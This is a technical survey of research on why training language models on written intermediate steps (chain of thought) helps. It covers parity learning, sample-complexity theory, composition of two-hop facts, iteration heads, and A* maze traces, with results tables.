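If traces work this way in language models too, text with written steps should produce more concentrated attention. The same paper tested this on GSM8K with two Alibaba models, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B. The second is a version of the first trained further on mathematical text that includes worked solutions.

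The measure is normalized attention entropy, which is the entropy of a head's attention weights at position i divided by log i, the value for uniform attention. It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. Each head's score is its lowest value over all positions in a text, averaged over the texts in the validation set.

Qwen2-7B had lower attention entropy on questions followed by worked solutions than on questions followed directly by the answer. On the texts with worked solutions, Qwen2-Math-7B had lower entropy than Qwen2-7B. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither shows that the written steps caused it. A worked solution adds positions, and a minimum over more positions tends to be lower, so length alone could explain some of the first difference. Any part of Qwen2-Math-7B's additional mathematical training could explain the second,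 since no comparison model was trained on similar text without the steps. The measurements were also taken on models reading finished solutions, whereas the parity result is about how quickly attention becomes concentrated during training.

### How the number of examples depends on trace length

Separate theoretical work sets aside the training procedure and studies how many examples a learner needs in principle. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up the framework that later papers share. Applying an unknown next-token rule T times produces the trace, ending with the answer. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a predictor whose error is at most ε.

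The size of the class enters through its VC dimension, d. For rules that output 0 or 1, this is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For an ordinary prediction problem with one output per question, the number of examples required is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner that chooses any rule reproducing all the training traces needs about d log T / ε examples, ignoring smaller factors. A dataset of m traces with T tokens each has mT places where a rule must predict a token. A class of VC dimension d can behave in at most about (mT)^d different ways at those places. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count, which produces the log T factor.

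Their general bound for learning from final answers alone is about T × d / ε examples, and they constructed classes that require a number of examples proportional to T × d. Direct-answer training can therefore need far more examples when the hidden computation is long. This advantage of traces depends on using the same rule at every step, as a language model does. Malach allowed a different predictor at each step, and his bounds grow linearly with T even with full traces.

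Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the logarithm by proving that, with full traces, the number of examples need not depend on T. However, their bound includes an extra factor, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than d. They also showed that linear growth is only the worst case for direct-answer training. For essentially any growth rate between constant and linear, such as √T, there is a class of rules for which the number of examples needed grows at that rate. For example, if each rule repeats one bit forever, the number stays constant because the last token is as informative as the whole trace.

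Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed the extra factor too. For binary tokens, learning requires (d + log(1/δ)) / ε examples up to a constant, the same as for ordinary prediction. Getting every token of a long trace right therefore takes no more examples, up to a constant, than getting one token right. No general bound can be lower, because a trace of length one is an ordinary prediction problem. For larger vocabularies, the result holds with the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, a related measure, in place of d.

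Li's learner is impractical because, for each new question, it builds a graph of all the traces that the class could produce for that question and the training questions together. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. The method draws random samples from the training data, trains one predictor on each sample until it reproduces every trace in that sample, and has the predictors vote on each token. For a trace of T tokens and a failure probability of δ, about log₂(2T/δ) predictors are enough, which is 18 when T is 1,000 and δ is 1 percent.

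Voting helps because a single predictor has to be right at all T steps, and Li showed that choosing one arbitrarily from those that fit the traces can reintroduce the factor of log T. With a vote, only a majority has to be right at each step, and different predictors can be wrong at different steps. The vote can also label new questions to train a single predictor, which keeps the same rate without more human-written traces.

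Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern for a learner that predicts one answer at a time and receives feedback after each. The number of mistakes it must make in the worst case does not depend on T when the feedback includes the trace, and grows at most logarithmically with T when the feedback is only the answer. But traces make little difference for one natural class, rules that compare a weighted sum of the last w tokens with a threshold. For these rules, the number of mistakes is proportional to w² with either kind of feedback.

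### How much a trace reveals about the answer

Bounds in terms of T do not distinguish an informative trace from a useless one. Their proofs also rely on getting the whole trace correct, although the test checks only the answer. In *CoT Information* (2025), Altabaa and colleagues measured how much a trace helps the learner rule out candidates that give wrong answers.

Let H be the set of candidate predictors, one of which is correct. For a tolerated error ε, consider only the candidates that answer more than a fraction ε of questions wrongly. CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest value among these candidates of

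−log P(candidate gives the correct trace and the correct answer),

where the probability is over a random question. The smallest value belongs to the bad candidate that is hardest to detect.

The sample bound follows in a few lines. A bad candidate matches one random training example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m independent examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). If H is finite, the probability that any bad candidate matches them all is at most |H| e^(−m·I(ε)). This falls to δ or below once

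m ≥ (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε).

The usual bound for direct-answer training has ε in place of I(ε). The CoT information I(ε) is never smaller than ε, because a candidate cannot match both the trace and the answer more often than it matches the answer. Suppose the tolerated error is 1 percent and every candidate above that error also writes a wrong trace on at least half the questions. Then I(0.01) is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and the bound falls by a factor of at least about 69. If the trace only repeats the question, I(0.01) is about 0.01 and the bound does not improve.

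Altabaa and colleagues extended the bound to infinite classes, proved lower bounds in terms of the same quantity, and computed it for two kinds of simulated task, finite automata and repeated linear thresholds. The number of examples learners needed in the simulations closely followed the predictions.

### Why the parity gap is not a lack of information

By this measure, the parity trace adds no information in the worst case. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4 and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 5, the two traces can differ only in the last token, and they do so when bits 4 and 5 differ, which is half the time. A single example therefore has a 50 percent chance of exposing the error. The answer alone gives the same chance of exposing any wrong set, so CoT information is log 2 with or without the trace.

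Joshi and colleagues' theorem for finite classes leads to the same conclusion. Whether or not the examples include traces, it bounds the number needed at about log |F| / ε, where |F| is the number of possible rules. There are at most 2ⁿ possible secret sets, so a number of question-answer pairs proportional to n/ε is enough to identify a good one without traces.

Gaussian elimination does this efficiently. Each question-answer pair is an equation modulo 2 with n unknowns, each of which is 1 if the corresponding input bit is secret and 0 otherwise. Slightly more than n random examples almost always determine the solution, and the algorithm finds it in about n³ operations. With 100 input bits, it needs a little over 100 examples, whereas the one-layer transformer trained without traces could not learn four secret bits within its limit of 10 million examples.

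Elimination succeeds because it adds one example to another to cancel unknowns. The training that Kim and Suzuki analyze computes a gradient from each example separately and averages these gradients, so it never combines examples in this way. Elimination also has to store about n equations of n bits each, which is more memory than the 2^Ω(k) theorem allows. The exponential gap therefore applies to learners with restricted access to the data or restricted memory, which cannot extract the information they need even though the answers contain it.

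Not all gradient-based methods fail. Wies and colleagues point out that their lower bound covers full gradient descent, which averages over the whole distribution, but not stochastic gradient descent. Others had already proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity in polynomial time from a specially designed starting network. Kim and Suzuki add that the earlier theorem behind the lower bound holds only for certain adversarial errors in the gradient, and rounding errors in real hardware are not chosen adversarially.

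The statistical framework also distinguishes having enough data from being able to use it. With m full traces of T steps each, learning becomes mT separate next-token problems. Joshi and colleagues show that if fitting a rule to these single steps is tractable, so is learning from traces. With answers alone, the learner must find a rule that produces the right output after T repetitions, which can be intractable even when each step is easy. For parity, a trace reduces the computation needed to learn, but not the data. For other tasks it may reduce both, so needing fewer examples does not by itself show which kind of help a model received.

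### What the simplifying assumptions contribute

All three proofs that gradient descent learns parity from traces build part of the solution into the model. Kim and Suzuki's feedforward function already computes two-bit parity, and their attention scores depend only on position. Such attention suits parity because the secret bits are always in the same places, but it would not work for a chain of lookups, where the entry to read next depends on the last value written. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* trains most of the feedforward network, but fixes the token embeddings and output weights and chooses a starting point that separates the groups of examples. Wies and colleagues train only the weights that carry the hidden state forward.

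Experiments suggest that these choices make the proofs possible but do not cause the effect. Standard GPT-2-style transformers and the BERT-sized model had none of the special starting weights, yet both showed a large gap between training with and without steps. The experiments do not test whether the mechanism extends beyond parity. In the running-parity proof, each written token depends on the current token and exactly one other, and the running-parity paper lists more general dependencies as future work.

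The rate-optimal statistical bounds require that some rule in the class reproduce every trace exactly. A single miscopied step can leave no such rule, though the 2025 analysis of CoT information includes a version for imperfect data. The gradient argument looks less sensitive to errors. If a random fraction p of the written two-bit parities at the lowest level were wrong, the average product that identifies the correct pair would fall from 1 to 1 − 2p and would still stand out when p is small, although Kim and Suzuki's theorem does not cover that case.

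The size of the steps may matter more than occasional errors. If each written token of a parity trace added three new secret bits instead of one, no single new bit would correlate with the token, and the learner would have to search over sets of three bits. People often skip steps that seem obvious to them when they write worked solutions, and the theory does not establish how many steps can be missing before the signal disappears. For parity, Wies and colleagues use a number of intermediate results proportional to n, and they leave open whether a fixed number would give a similar advantage.

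## The view that written steps teach reusable sub-procedures

On the third account, CoT supervision trains small operations, such as looking up one fact or updating one total, that the model can then apply to new cases and chain together. Questions that require chaining facts test this idea better than parity does, because in parity the secret bits are in the same positions in every example, so a model can succeed without combining anything in a new way.

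Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. For the question "When was Barack's wife born?", the target text is "1964" in direct-answer training and "Michelle 1964" under CoT supervision. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. Each token in the CoT target answers a simpler question that the model has also been trained on separately. If the model has learned the two lookups as separate operations, it should be able to chain them for people who never appeared in a combined question during training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) calls this ability systematic generalization and distinguishes it from success on familiar combinations and on longer chains.

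### Why direct-answer models fail on unfamiliar facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested direct-answer training on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 individual facts and on two-hop questions that used only 95 percent of them. After about 14,000 updates, the model had fitted the training data but had never scored above 9.2 percent on new two-hop questions about the same 95 percent of facts. It approached 100 percent only after about 50 times as many updates, a case of grokking. On two-hop questions about the other 5 percent of facts, it still scored zero after 2 million updates.

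To find out why, they used activation patching and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer's hidden states to see which token they favor. The first five layers look up Michelle and store the result at the position of the word "wife". The later layers combine it with "born in" to look up 1964. The model needs a second copy of Michelle's birth year in its upper layers because her name isn't available until the lower layers have run. Training on single facts requires only one copy, so nothing pushes gradient descent to store another for facts that never serve as the second hop in training.

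The same circuit may explain why the model groks. In a run with 7.2 two-hop questions for each familiar fact, memorizing everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while the two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. The model memorizes first, but weight decay favors the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay sped up the switch to the circuit. On comparison questions, by contrast, direct-answer models did learn to compare unfamiliar entities. This fits the explanation, since neither lookup in a comparison depends on the other and the same layers can do both.

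*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested this diagnosis by changing one hop at a time. Direct-answer models could learn to handle an unfamiliar first fact but not an unfamiliar second one. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, raised accuracy substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. In another experiment, the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, so that one copy of a fact could serve both hops. When both facts were unfamiliar, accuracy reached 84 percent in a GPT-style model and 54 percent in a Llama-style one.

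Sharing weights does not make the lookups fully reusable. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught weight-sharing models 2,000 new facts after the original training. The models could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. The researchers also produced a model whose accuracy rose late, as in grokking, even though its middle layers did not recover the bridge entity. High accuracy on unseen questions therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the intended sub-procedure.

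Writing the bridge entity avoids the storage problem. Once "Michelle" is in the text, it enters at the first layer, and the layers that learned her birth year as a single fact can retrieve the year. The benefit comes from an extra pass through the model, which fits the added-computation account. But eight layers were already deep enough for two lookups, and a single pass failed because the layers that had to do the second lookup had no copy of the second fact.

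### Four tasks with and without traces

Pengmei and colleagues tested a wider range of operations on their GPT-2-style models, again keeping 10 percent of the entities out of the combined questions. Besides comparison and chained lookups (which they call composition), the tasks included sorting and intersection. In an intersection question, the model must find the one entity that meets several conditions, such as having a given value for each of two attributes.

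The table shows accuracy on the held-out 10 percent of entities, from the runs with the most training data. Every model scored 100 percent on familiar entities.

| Task | Answer, direct | Answer, with trace | Steps in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing three entities | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sorting three entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Sorting four entities | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Two chained lookups | 0% | 100% | 100% |
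| Intersection, two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |
| Intersection, three conditions | 0% | 7% | 84% |

The direct-answer scores for sorting are close to chance. A model that listed the named entities in random order would get the whole order right 17 percent of the time for three entities and 4 percent for four. Pengmei and colleagues say they give partial credit for each correctly placed name, which would raise these chance scores to 33 and 25 percent. Under either scoring rule, the direct-answer model had learned nothing useful about ordering unfamiliar entities.

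The trace for sorting repeats each entity with its value before giving the order. The model still has to work out the order in its hidden states, which may be why accuracy falls from 92 to 83 percent when a fourth entity is added, even though the written values remain almost perfect.

Traces did not help a Mamba model with the same number of parameters, which carries a compressed running state forward instead of using attention. After training on comparisons of five entities, its accuracy was perfect on familiar entities and near zero on held-out ones, with or without traces. Correct intermediate steps are therefore not enough to teach a reusable operation, though one task and one training setting are too little evidence to identify which feature of the transformer made the difference.

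### The step that the trace did not break down

Intersection is the clearest failure. The trace lists every entity that meets the first condition, then every entity that meets the second, and so on. It then gives the names that appear in all the lists, followed by the answer. With 1,000 entities and 51 possible values, each list has about 20 names if the values are spread evenly. The model wrote the steps with 93 percent accuracy for two conditions and 84 percent for three, but almost never gave the right answer.

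Removing the summary raised the accuracy of the written steps to 100 percent but left answer accuracy at 1 percent. Asking for the count before the lists gave only 2 or 3 percent accuracy on the steps, presumably because the model had to find the overlap before it had retrieved anything to compare.

The model learned to retrieve the lists, for which the trace contains many separate examples, but not to find their common member, which the trace presents as a single step. The training data include the correct result of that step but not the checks that lead to it. A finer trace could record whether each name in the first list occurs in the second. Pengmei and colleagues did not test one, so their results show a limit of these trace formats and not of CoT supervision in general. They attribute the failure to the amount of computation intersection requires, which is greater than for the other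 tasks because the model has to keep track of several sets at once. A finer trace would also reduce that computation, so its success would not show which explanation is correct.

### Fitting the learning curve

Pengmei and colleagues describe accuracy on held-out entities with an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of training time:

Acc(t) = L / (1 + exp(−s × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))).

Here t is the number of updates, L is the final accuracy that the curve approaches, t₀ is the point at which accuracy reaches half of L, and s is the steepness. They compare this with autocatalysis, a chemical reaction whose product speeds up its own formation. In that analogy, the first correct internal structure helps to form more of it, so the growth of accuracy depends both on what the model has learned and on what it has left to learn:

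dAcc/dt = r × Acc × (L − Acc).

This equation produces a logistic curve in t, not in log t, so the curve they fit is not the one that autocatalysis predicts. They use an approximation to convert one into the other, which amounts to matching the slopes of the two curves at the midpoint:

r = s / (t₀ × L × ln 10).

For sorting three entities, with 3.6 combined questions for each single fact, the fitted values are L = 0.887, s = 5.67 and t₀ = 86,000. The rate is then

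5.67 / (86,000 × 0.887 × 2.303) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per update.

At the midpoint, this is a gain of about 0.6 percentage points per 1,000 updates. With 12.6 combined questions per fact, the midpoint comes earlier, at 55,000 updates, and the rate rises to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Some of the other fits are less reliable. For sorting five entities with the smallest dataset, the fitted midpoint is 200,000 updates, where training ended. The run therefore covered only the lower half of the curve, so the ceiling of 74 percent is an extrapolation, and the calculated rate depends on it. Of the direct-answer fits used for comparison, one has its midpoint at 280,000 updates, after the run ended, and another has a ceiling of 105 percent. The rates also don't fall steadily as sorting gets harder. For example, with the smallest dataset, the rate for five entities is slightly higher than for four.

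For comparisons of three entities with the smallest dataset, the model trained with traces took about 16,000 updates to reach 47 percent accuracy, half its fitted ceiling. The direct-answer model took about 120,000 updates to reach half of its own ceiling, which was only 30 percent accuracy, so the difference in learning speed does not depend on these doubtful ceilings alone. The claim that traces also raise the ceiling is weaker. With the largest dataset, the fitted ceiling for picking the largest of three values was 99 percent without traces and 95 percent with them.

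### Does the chemical analogy explain the speedup?

To explain the rates, Pengmei and colleagues borrow the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature and to an energy barrier that the molecules must overcome. In their version, harder tasks have higher barriers, and more combined questions raise the effective temperature T. A trace acts like a catalyst, replacing one high barrier with two lower ones:

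r ∝ exp(−Δ_trace / T) + exp(−Δ_answer / T),

where Δ_trace is the barrier to learning the trace and Δ_answer is the barrier to learning the answer once the trace is available.

Adding rates is correct for parallel routes, when either one is enough to produce the result, but a model that answers by way of its trace must learn both to write the trace and to use it. Suppose that learning to write the trace would take 10,000 updates and learning to use it 90,000. Adding the rates gives 1/9,000, so the whole task would take 9,000 updates, less than either part. Learning one part after the other would actually take 100,000 updates, and learning both at the same time would still take 90,000.

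On Intersection, the model learned most of the trace, so the first term should be well above zero. The formula then predicts that the whole task is learnable at about that rate, even if the second barrier is too high to cross. But accuracy on the answers stayed near zero. In a formula for stages that must all succeed, the slowest stage would limit the result.

Pengmei and colleagues also infer the barriers and temperature only from the learning curves that these quantities are meant to explain, so the equation describes a trend (more data, faster learning) without testing why it occurs. A sum might suit a model with two alternative ways to answer, and early in training these models do get more answers right than complete sequences. But the second way would then be answering from the question alone, which the second term does not represent.

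### What the trace changes inside the model

Internal measurements give some support to the idea of separate operations. In the direct-answer models used for comparison, a linear probe found little information about the answer in the early layers and progressively more toward the output. When hidden states were patched, those with the strongest effect were in roughly the first seven layers. This is what one would expect if the model retrieves the values early and gradually turns them into an answer.

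In models trained with traces, by contrast, probes could recover the answer to a comparison at every depth, but patching single states found no clear path to it, and patching found no clear path in sorting either. For two chained lookups, patching did find strong effects on particular tokens in the middle and upper layers, in a serial pattern. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that traces lead the model to a computation that suits each task. The lookup result fits that conclusion best, because each stage depends on an identifiable earlier token. However, they had no successful direct-answer model to compare it with, and the heatmaps do not show whether the same lookup circuit serves both hops.

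### An iteration head, step by step

More direct evidence of a reusable circuit comes from a simpler family of tasks. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on procedures that read a list and update a running state s_t = F(s_(t−1), x_t), where x_t is the next input and F is the update rule. For parity of the whole input, F adds the new bit to the running total modulo 2.

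Take the input 1 0 1 1, followed by a marker for the end of the input. The correct trace is 1 1 0 1. If the model has written the first two states, its text so far is

1 0 1 1 [end] 1 1

and it must work out the third state. The circuit does this in four steps.

1. The first attention head finds the end marker and retrieves its position, which is 5. The current position is 7.
2. The first feedforward network computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the position of the next input to read.
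3. The second attention head retrieves the input at position 3, which is 1.
4. The second feedforward network combines this with the last written state, also 1. Their sum modulo 2 is 0, so the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call the attention pattern an iteration head. Only the last step depends on the update rule F. The earlier steps find the next item on the list, and would work equally well for copying, parity or another update rule.

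The trained models' attention closely matched this design. On parity, after the end marker, the first head attended almost entirely to that marker, and the second moved along the input one position at a time, whatever the bits were. Blocking every attention route except these two left accuracy perfect, while blocking either of the two reduced it to near random.

The models learned short inputs first and then longer and longer ones, so the accuracy curves looked like a staircase. Forming the circuit also required hidden states large enough for the model to represent positions and subtract them. When the hidden states were small, some models worked around this by combining neighboring inputs in the first layer and having the second head attend only to every other position.

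### Transferring the head to another task

If the iteration head is a separate operation, a model should be able to keep it while learning a new update rule. Cabannes and colleagues first trained a model to copy a list, then froze everything except the second feedforward network and trained it on parity. The model reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the parity data. It had already learned which tokens to attend to from copying, so only the rule for combining the two tokens had to change.

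In a second experiment, every weight could change. A model first spent 200 passes learning to update a state by multiplying it by the next input and adding 1, modulo 11. It then needed fewer than 30 more passes to learn parity, while a model trained on parity from the start needed about 1,000. Cabannes and colleagues offer an intuition for this difference but did not measure its cause. The order of the inputs matters in the multiplication task, which rules out many alternative methods and may make the iteration head easier to learn. Parity allows many solutions, which may pull the weights in competing directions.

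Both experiments show transfer with further training, but they don't show a model applying a sub-procedure to a new task immediately. An iteration head is also not the only way to solve these problems, since a one-layer transformer, which cannot contain the two-layer circuit, learned to write correct parity traces. For parity on inputs of up to 32 bits, models with small hidden states did better with direct answers than with traces, because adding the bits was easier for them than subtracting positions. A model may therefore learn a reusable operation from traces, but writing a correct trace does not prove that it has.

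### A two-stage circuit for chained facts

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, returned to the two-hop task that direct-answer models had failed to grok on unfamiliar facts. They kept the same number of entities and relations and the same 95-to-5 split, but trained an eight-layer transformer to write the bridge entity. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on new questions about familiar facts within about 4,000 updates, and also learned to answer many questions about facts it had seen only on their own.

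Logit lens and patching experiments showed a two-stage circuit, with one stage for each token the model writes. On the first pass, the lower layers retrieve "Michelle" and the upper layers carry the name to the output. On the second pass, the circuit drops "Barack" and "wife" and uses only "born in" and the newly written "Michelle" to find 1964. This second pass is very close to answering the single-fact question about Michelle, which explains why the model can find her birth year without having seen it in a two-hop question.

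Yao and colleagues used the logit lens to find the bridge entity in the model trained with traces. It appeared at layer 3 for familiar facts and at layer 5 for unfamiliar ones. In the direct-answer model, it appeared at layer 5 for familiar facts. They suggest that finding it earlier leaves more layers for the second hop. That reasoning applies to a model that does both hops in one pass, but a model that writes out the steps starts the second hop again from the first layer, with all eight layers available, so the earlier retrieval probably isn't why traces help. They also found that two layers were enough to learn the task with traces.

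Their theoretical explanation divides the gap between training and unfamiliar test questions into two parts: how much the distribution of intermediate steps changes for a given question, and how much the distribution of answers changes for a given question and its steps. If both changes are small, the bound on the test error is also small. The bound identifies what a model has to carry over from training, but it does not prove that gradient descent will produce a model that does. When a question never occurs in training, the step that follows it depends on how the model extends what it learned from other questions, not on the training data alone. The evidence for this part of the argument is the circuit analysis.

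Yao and colleagues found that models could succeed earlier on unfamiliar facts when trained with fewer two-hop examples per single fact, unless the number became too small. But in the sorting experiments, more combined questions led to earlier success. One possible reason for the difference is that single facts already teach the lookup used in a two-hop question, so the model mainly has to learn when to apply it, whereas single facts don't teach a model to sort.

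### Errors in one stage or both

If the two lookups are separate operations, errors in the training data for one should leave the other mostly intact. Yao and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by replacing entities in the two-hop traces with random ones. When only the final entity could be wrong, error rates below 20 percent had little effect. At higher rates, final accuracy fell on both familiar and unfamiliar facts, but the damage was mainly in the circuit for the second lookup, and the circuit for the first remained well formed.

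Replacing both the bridge entity and the final entity did much more harm, even when it affected only 5 or 10 percent of the examples. This supports the idea of two stages, because a wrong bridge entity gives the first lookup a false target and the second a false starting point. But the single facts in the training data were still correct, which may have reduced the effect of the errors. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about tasks such as sorting, where the traces are the only examples of the operation.

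### How small the steps need to be

The failure on intersection suggested that a trace teaches only the operations it breaks down finely enough. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied how much detail the training traces contained by keeping each step with a probability of 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list, which is the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting other numbers. Another was to count the routes to a goal when some positions are blocked and each move covers one, two or three places. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on both.

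The models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were then tested on lists of 10. Those trained on complete traces scored 75 percent on the new length, compared with 14 percent for those trained on direct answers. For counting routes, the scores were 81 and 21 percent. If anything, the comparison favors direct-answer training, because its score depended only on the answer, while the score for traces also depended on the intermediate results. Even with 10 million examples, direct-answer models reached only about 30 percent on the new lengths.

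Models trained on more complete traces generally did better on the new lengths, and keeping only 30 to 50 percent of the steps hurt performance. The difference was clear on small datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, where models trained on complete traces scored about 55 to 75 percent and those trained on fewer steps stayed below 40 percent.

This fits the sub-procedure account, but random deletion not only makes some steps larger but also makes the target unpredictable, because the omitted step varies from example to example. A cleaner test would compare several complete trace formats, each with a fixed step size. In preliminary experiments, Wang, Huang and colleagues removed a fixed portion of each trace, and they report that this also caused a large drop in performance on the new lengths.

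The choice of test length also matters, because the trace for a list of 10 numbers is the same as the beginning of the trace for a list of 16 that starts with those numbers. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the result to this overlap. Training on long traces covers the intermediate steps of shorter problems, so the model can answer a question of an untrained length through a series of familiar predictions. It has practiced updating its state at every position it needs, though it still has to recognize when to stop. The experiment shows that steps can help a model handle an untrained length, but not that the procedure would work on lists longer than any in training.

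Wang, Huang and colleagues also found a large effect from repeating information already in the question. In a third task, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small pretrained model, had to recover equations from examples and use them to calculate new values. Some traces restated the relevant conditions before each subtask, and others did not. In the harder version of the task, accuracy on a combination of variables and equations absent from training was 95 percent with the repetition and 13 percent without it. Restating the conditions puts the inputs to each operation next to where the model uses them, without adding any facts. A step's usefulness can therefore depend on its layout as well as on the operation it records.

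## The view that the form of the steps matters more than their meaning

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue against the natural assumption that a model found its answer through the search or calculation it wrote out first. They accept that training on traces raises accuracy, but claim that the gain does not show that the model has learned the procedure the traces describe. They also cite a study in which people accepted more wrong answers when they saw a trace with the answer.

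Part of their case is about how models learn to write traces. A model trained to imitate text reproduces the phrases people use while working, whether or not those phrases match anything in its own computation. The "aha" that DeepSeek-AI highlighted in one of R1's traces changes the model's next pass only by adding one token to the input. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, does not fix this, because a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

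A trace could therefore help without being a sound derivation. To test this, researchers need a task in which a program can check every trace, and they need to train some models on wrong traces.

### Mazes with a checkable search record

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *Beyond Semantics*. Each problem is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls with a start and a goal, and the answer is a list of moves from one to the other. The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell the score

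f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, moves it to a closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list, until it reaches the goal. The trace has one entry for each cell that A* adds ("create") or closes ("close"), with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h.

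The model used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. It started with random weights, so everything it learned about mazes came from the 500,000 training problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on mazes without loops and others on grids with randomly placed walls, where loops can occur. They tested each model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators.

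A validator program replayed every trace with its own open and closed lists. It rejected a trace if even one entry was malformed, explored a wall or closed a cell that was not on the open list. It also rejected a trace if the search never reached the goal or if the model's final plan differed from the path that the search had found.

After training on correct traces, the loop-free model solved 79.9 percent of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7 percent of its correct plans followed a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2 percent of new random-wall mazes, but almost one in five of its correct plans followed an invalid trace. In a smaller run, that proportion rose to 48 percent on mazes whose A* traces were longer than any in training.

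Valmeekam and colleagues' error counts suggest a fairly tight link between valid traces and correct answers, although the researchers describe it as loose. Across all five test sets, only about 10 percent of the random-wall model's invalid traces led to a correct plan, while nearly all of its valid ones did. Part of that difference comes from the definition of validity, which counts a trace as invalid if it does not match the plan. Hard mazes may also cause errors in both the trace and the plan. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model needs a meaningful trace.

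### Traces from the wrong maze

To test that directly, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the same problems and answers but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the A* trace of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of correct plans. Mazes in the first three test sets have no loops, while those in the last two can have them.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
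|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Even so, on Wilson mazes the model trained on swapped traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces and far better than the one trained without traces. On random-wall mazes, swapped traces beat correct ones by an even wider margin, and a second run from different starting weights gave the same ordering. There is no run without traces for random-wall mazes, so it is unclear how much either kind of trace helped there.

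In a further experiment with 50,000 problems, they swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first as the proportion of swapped traces rose, then recovered as it approached 100 percent. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces. Another possible explanation is that a model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them, whereas a model trained on a mixed dataset sees traces that are only sometimes useful for predicting the answer and can otherwise mislead it.

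They then trained the models further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the others. On Wilson mazes, this raised the swapped model's accuracy from 83.3 to 99.5 percent and the correct-trace model's from 79.9 to 89.6 percent. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2 to 89.1 percent. But the share of its correct plans that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent, so higher accuracy after reinforcement learning is not evidence of sounder traces.

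Kambhampati and colleagues count truncated traces as further support. *Dualformer* (2024) trained transformers on A* traces with some steps randomly removed, and planning improved. This is weaker evidence than swapping, because the remaining steps are still true of the maze.

### Wrong facts before right answers

The position paper also describes a question-answering experiment in which incorrect traces outperformed correct ones. The full results, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), are more mixed.

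The experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. In one example, a passage lists a man's jobs, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace includes the time relation ("during") and his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace includes a different relation and an irrelevant job. Both traces end with the right answer, the museum.

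| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
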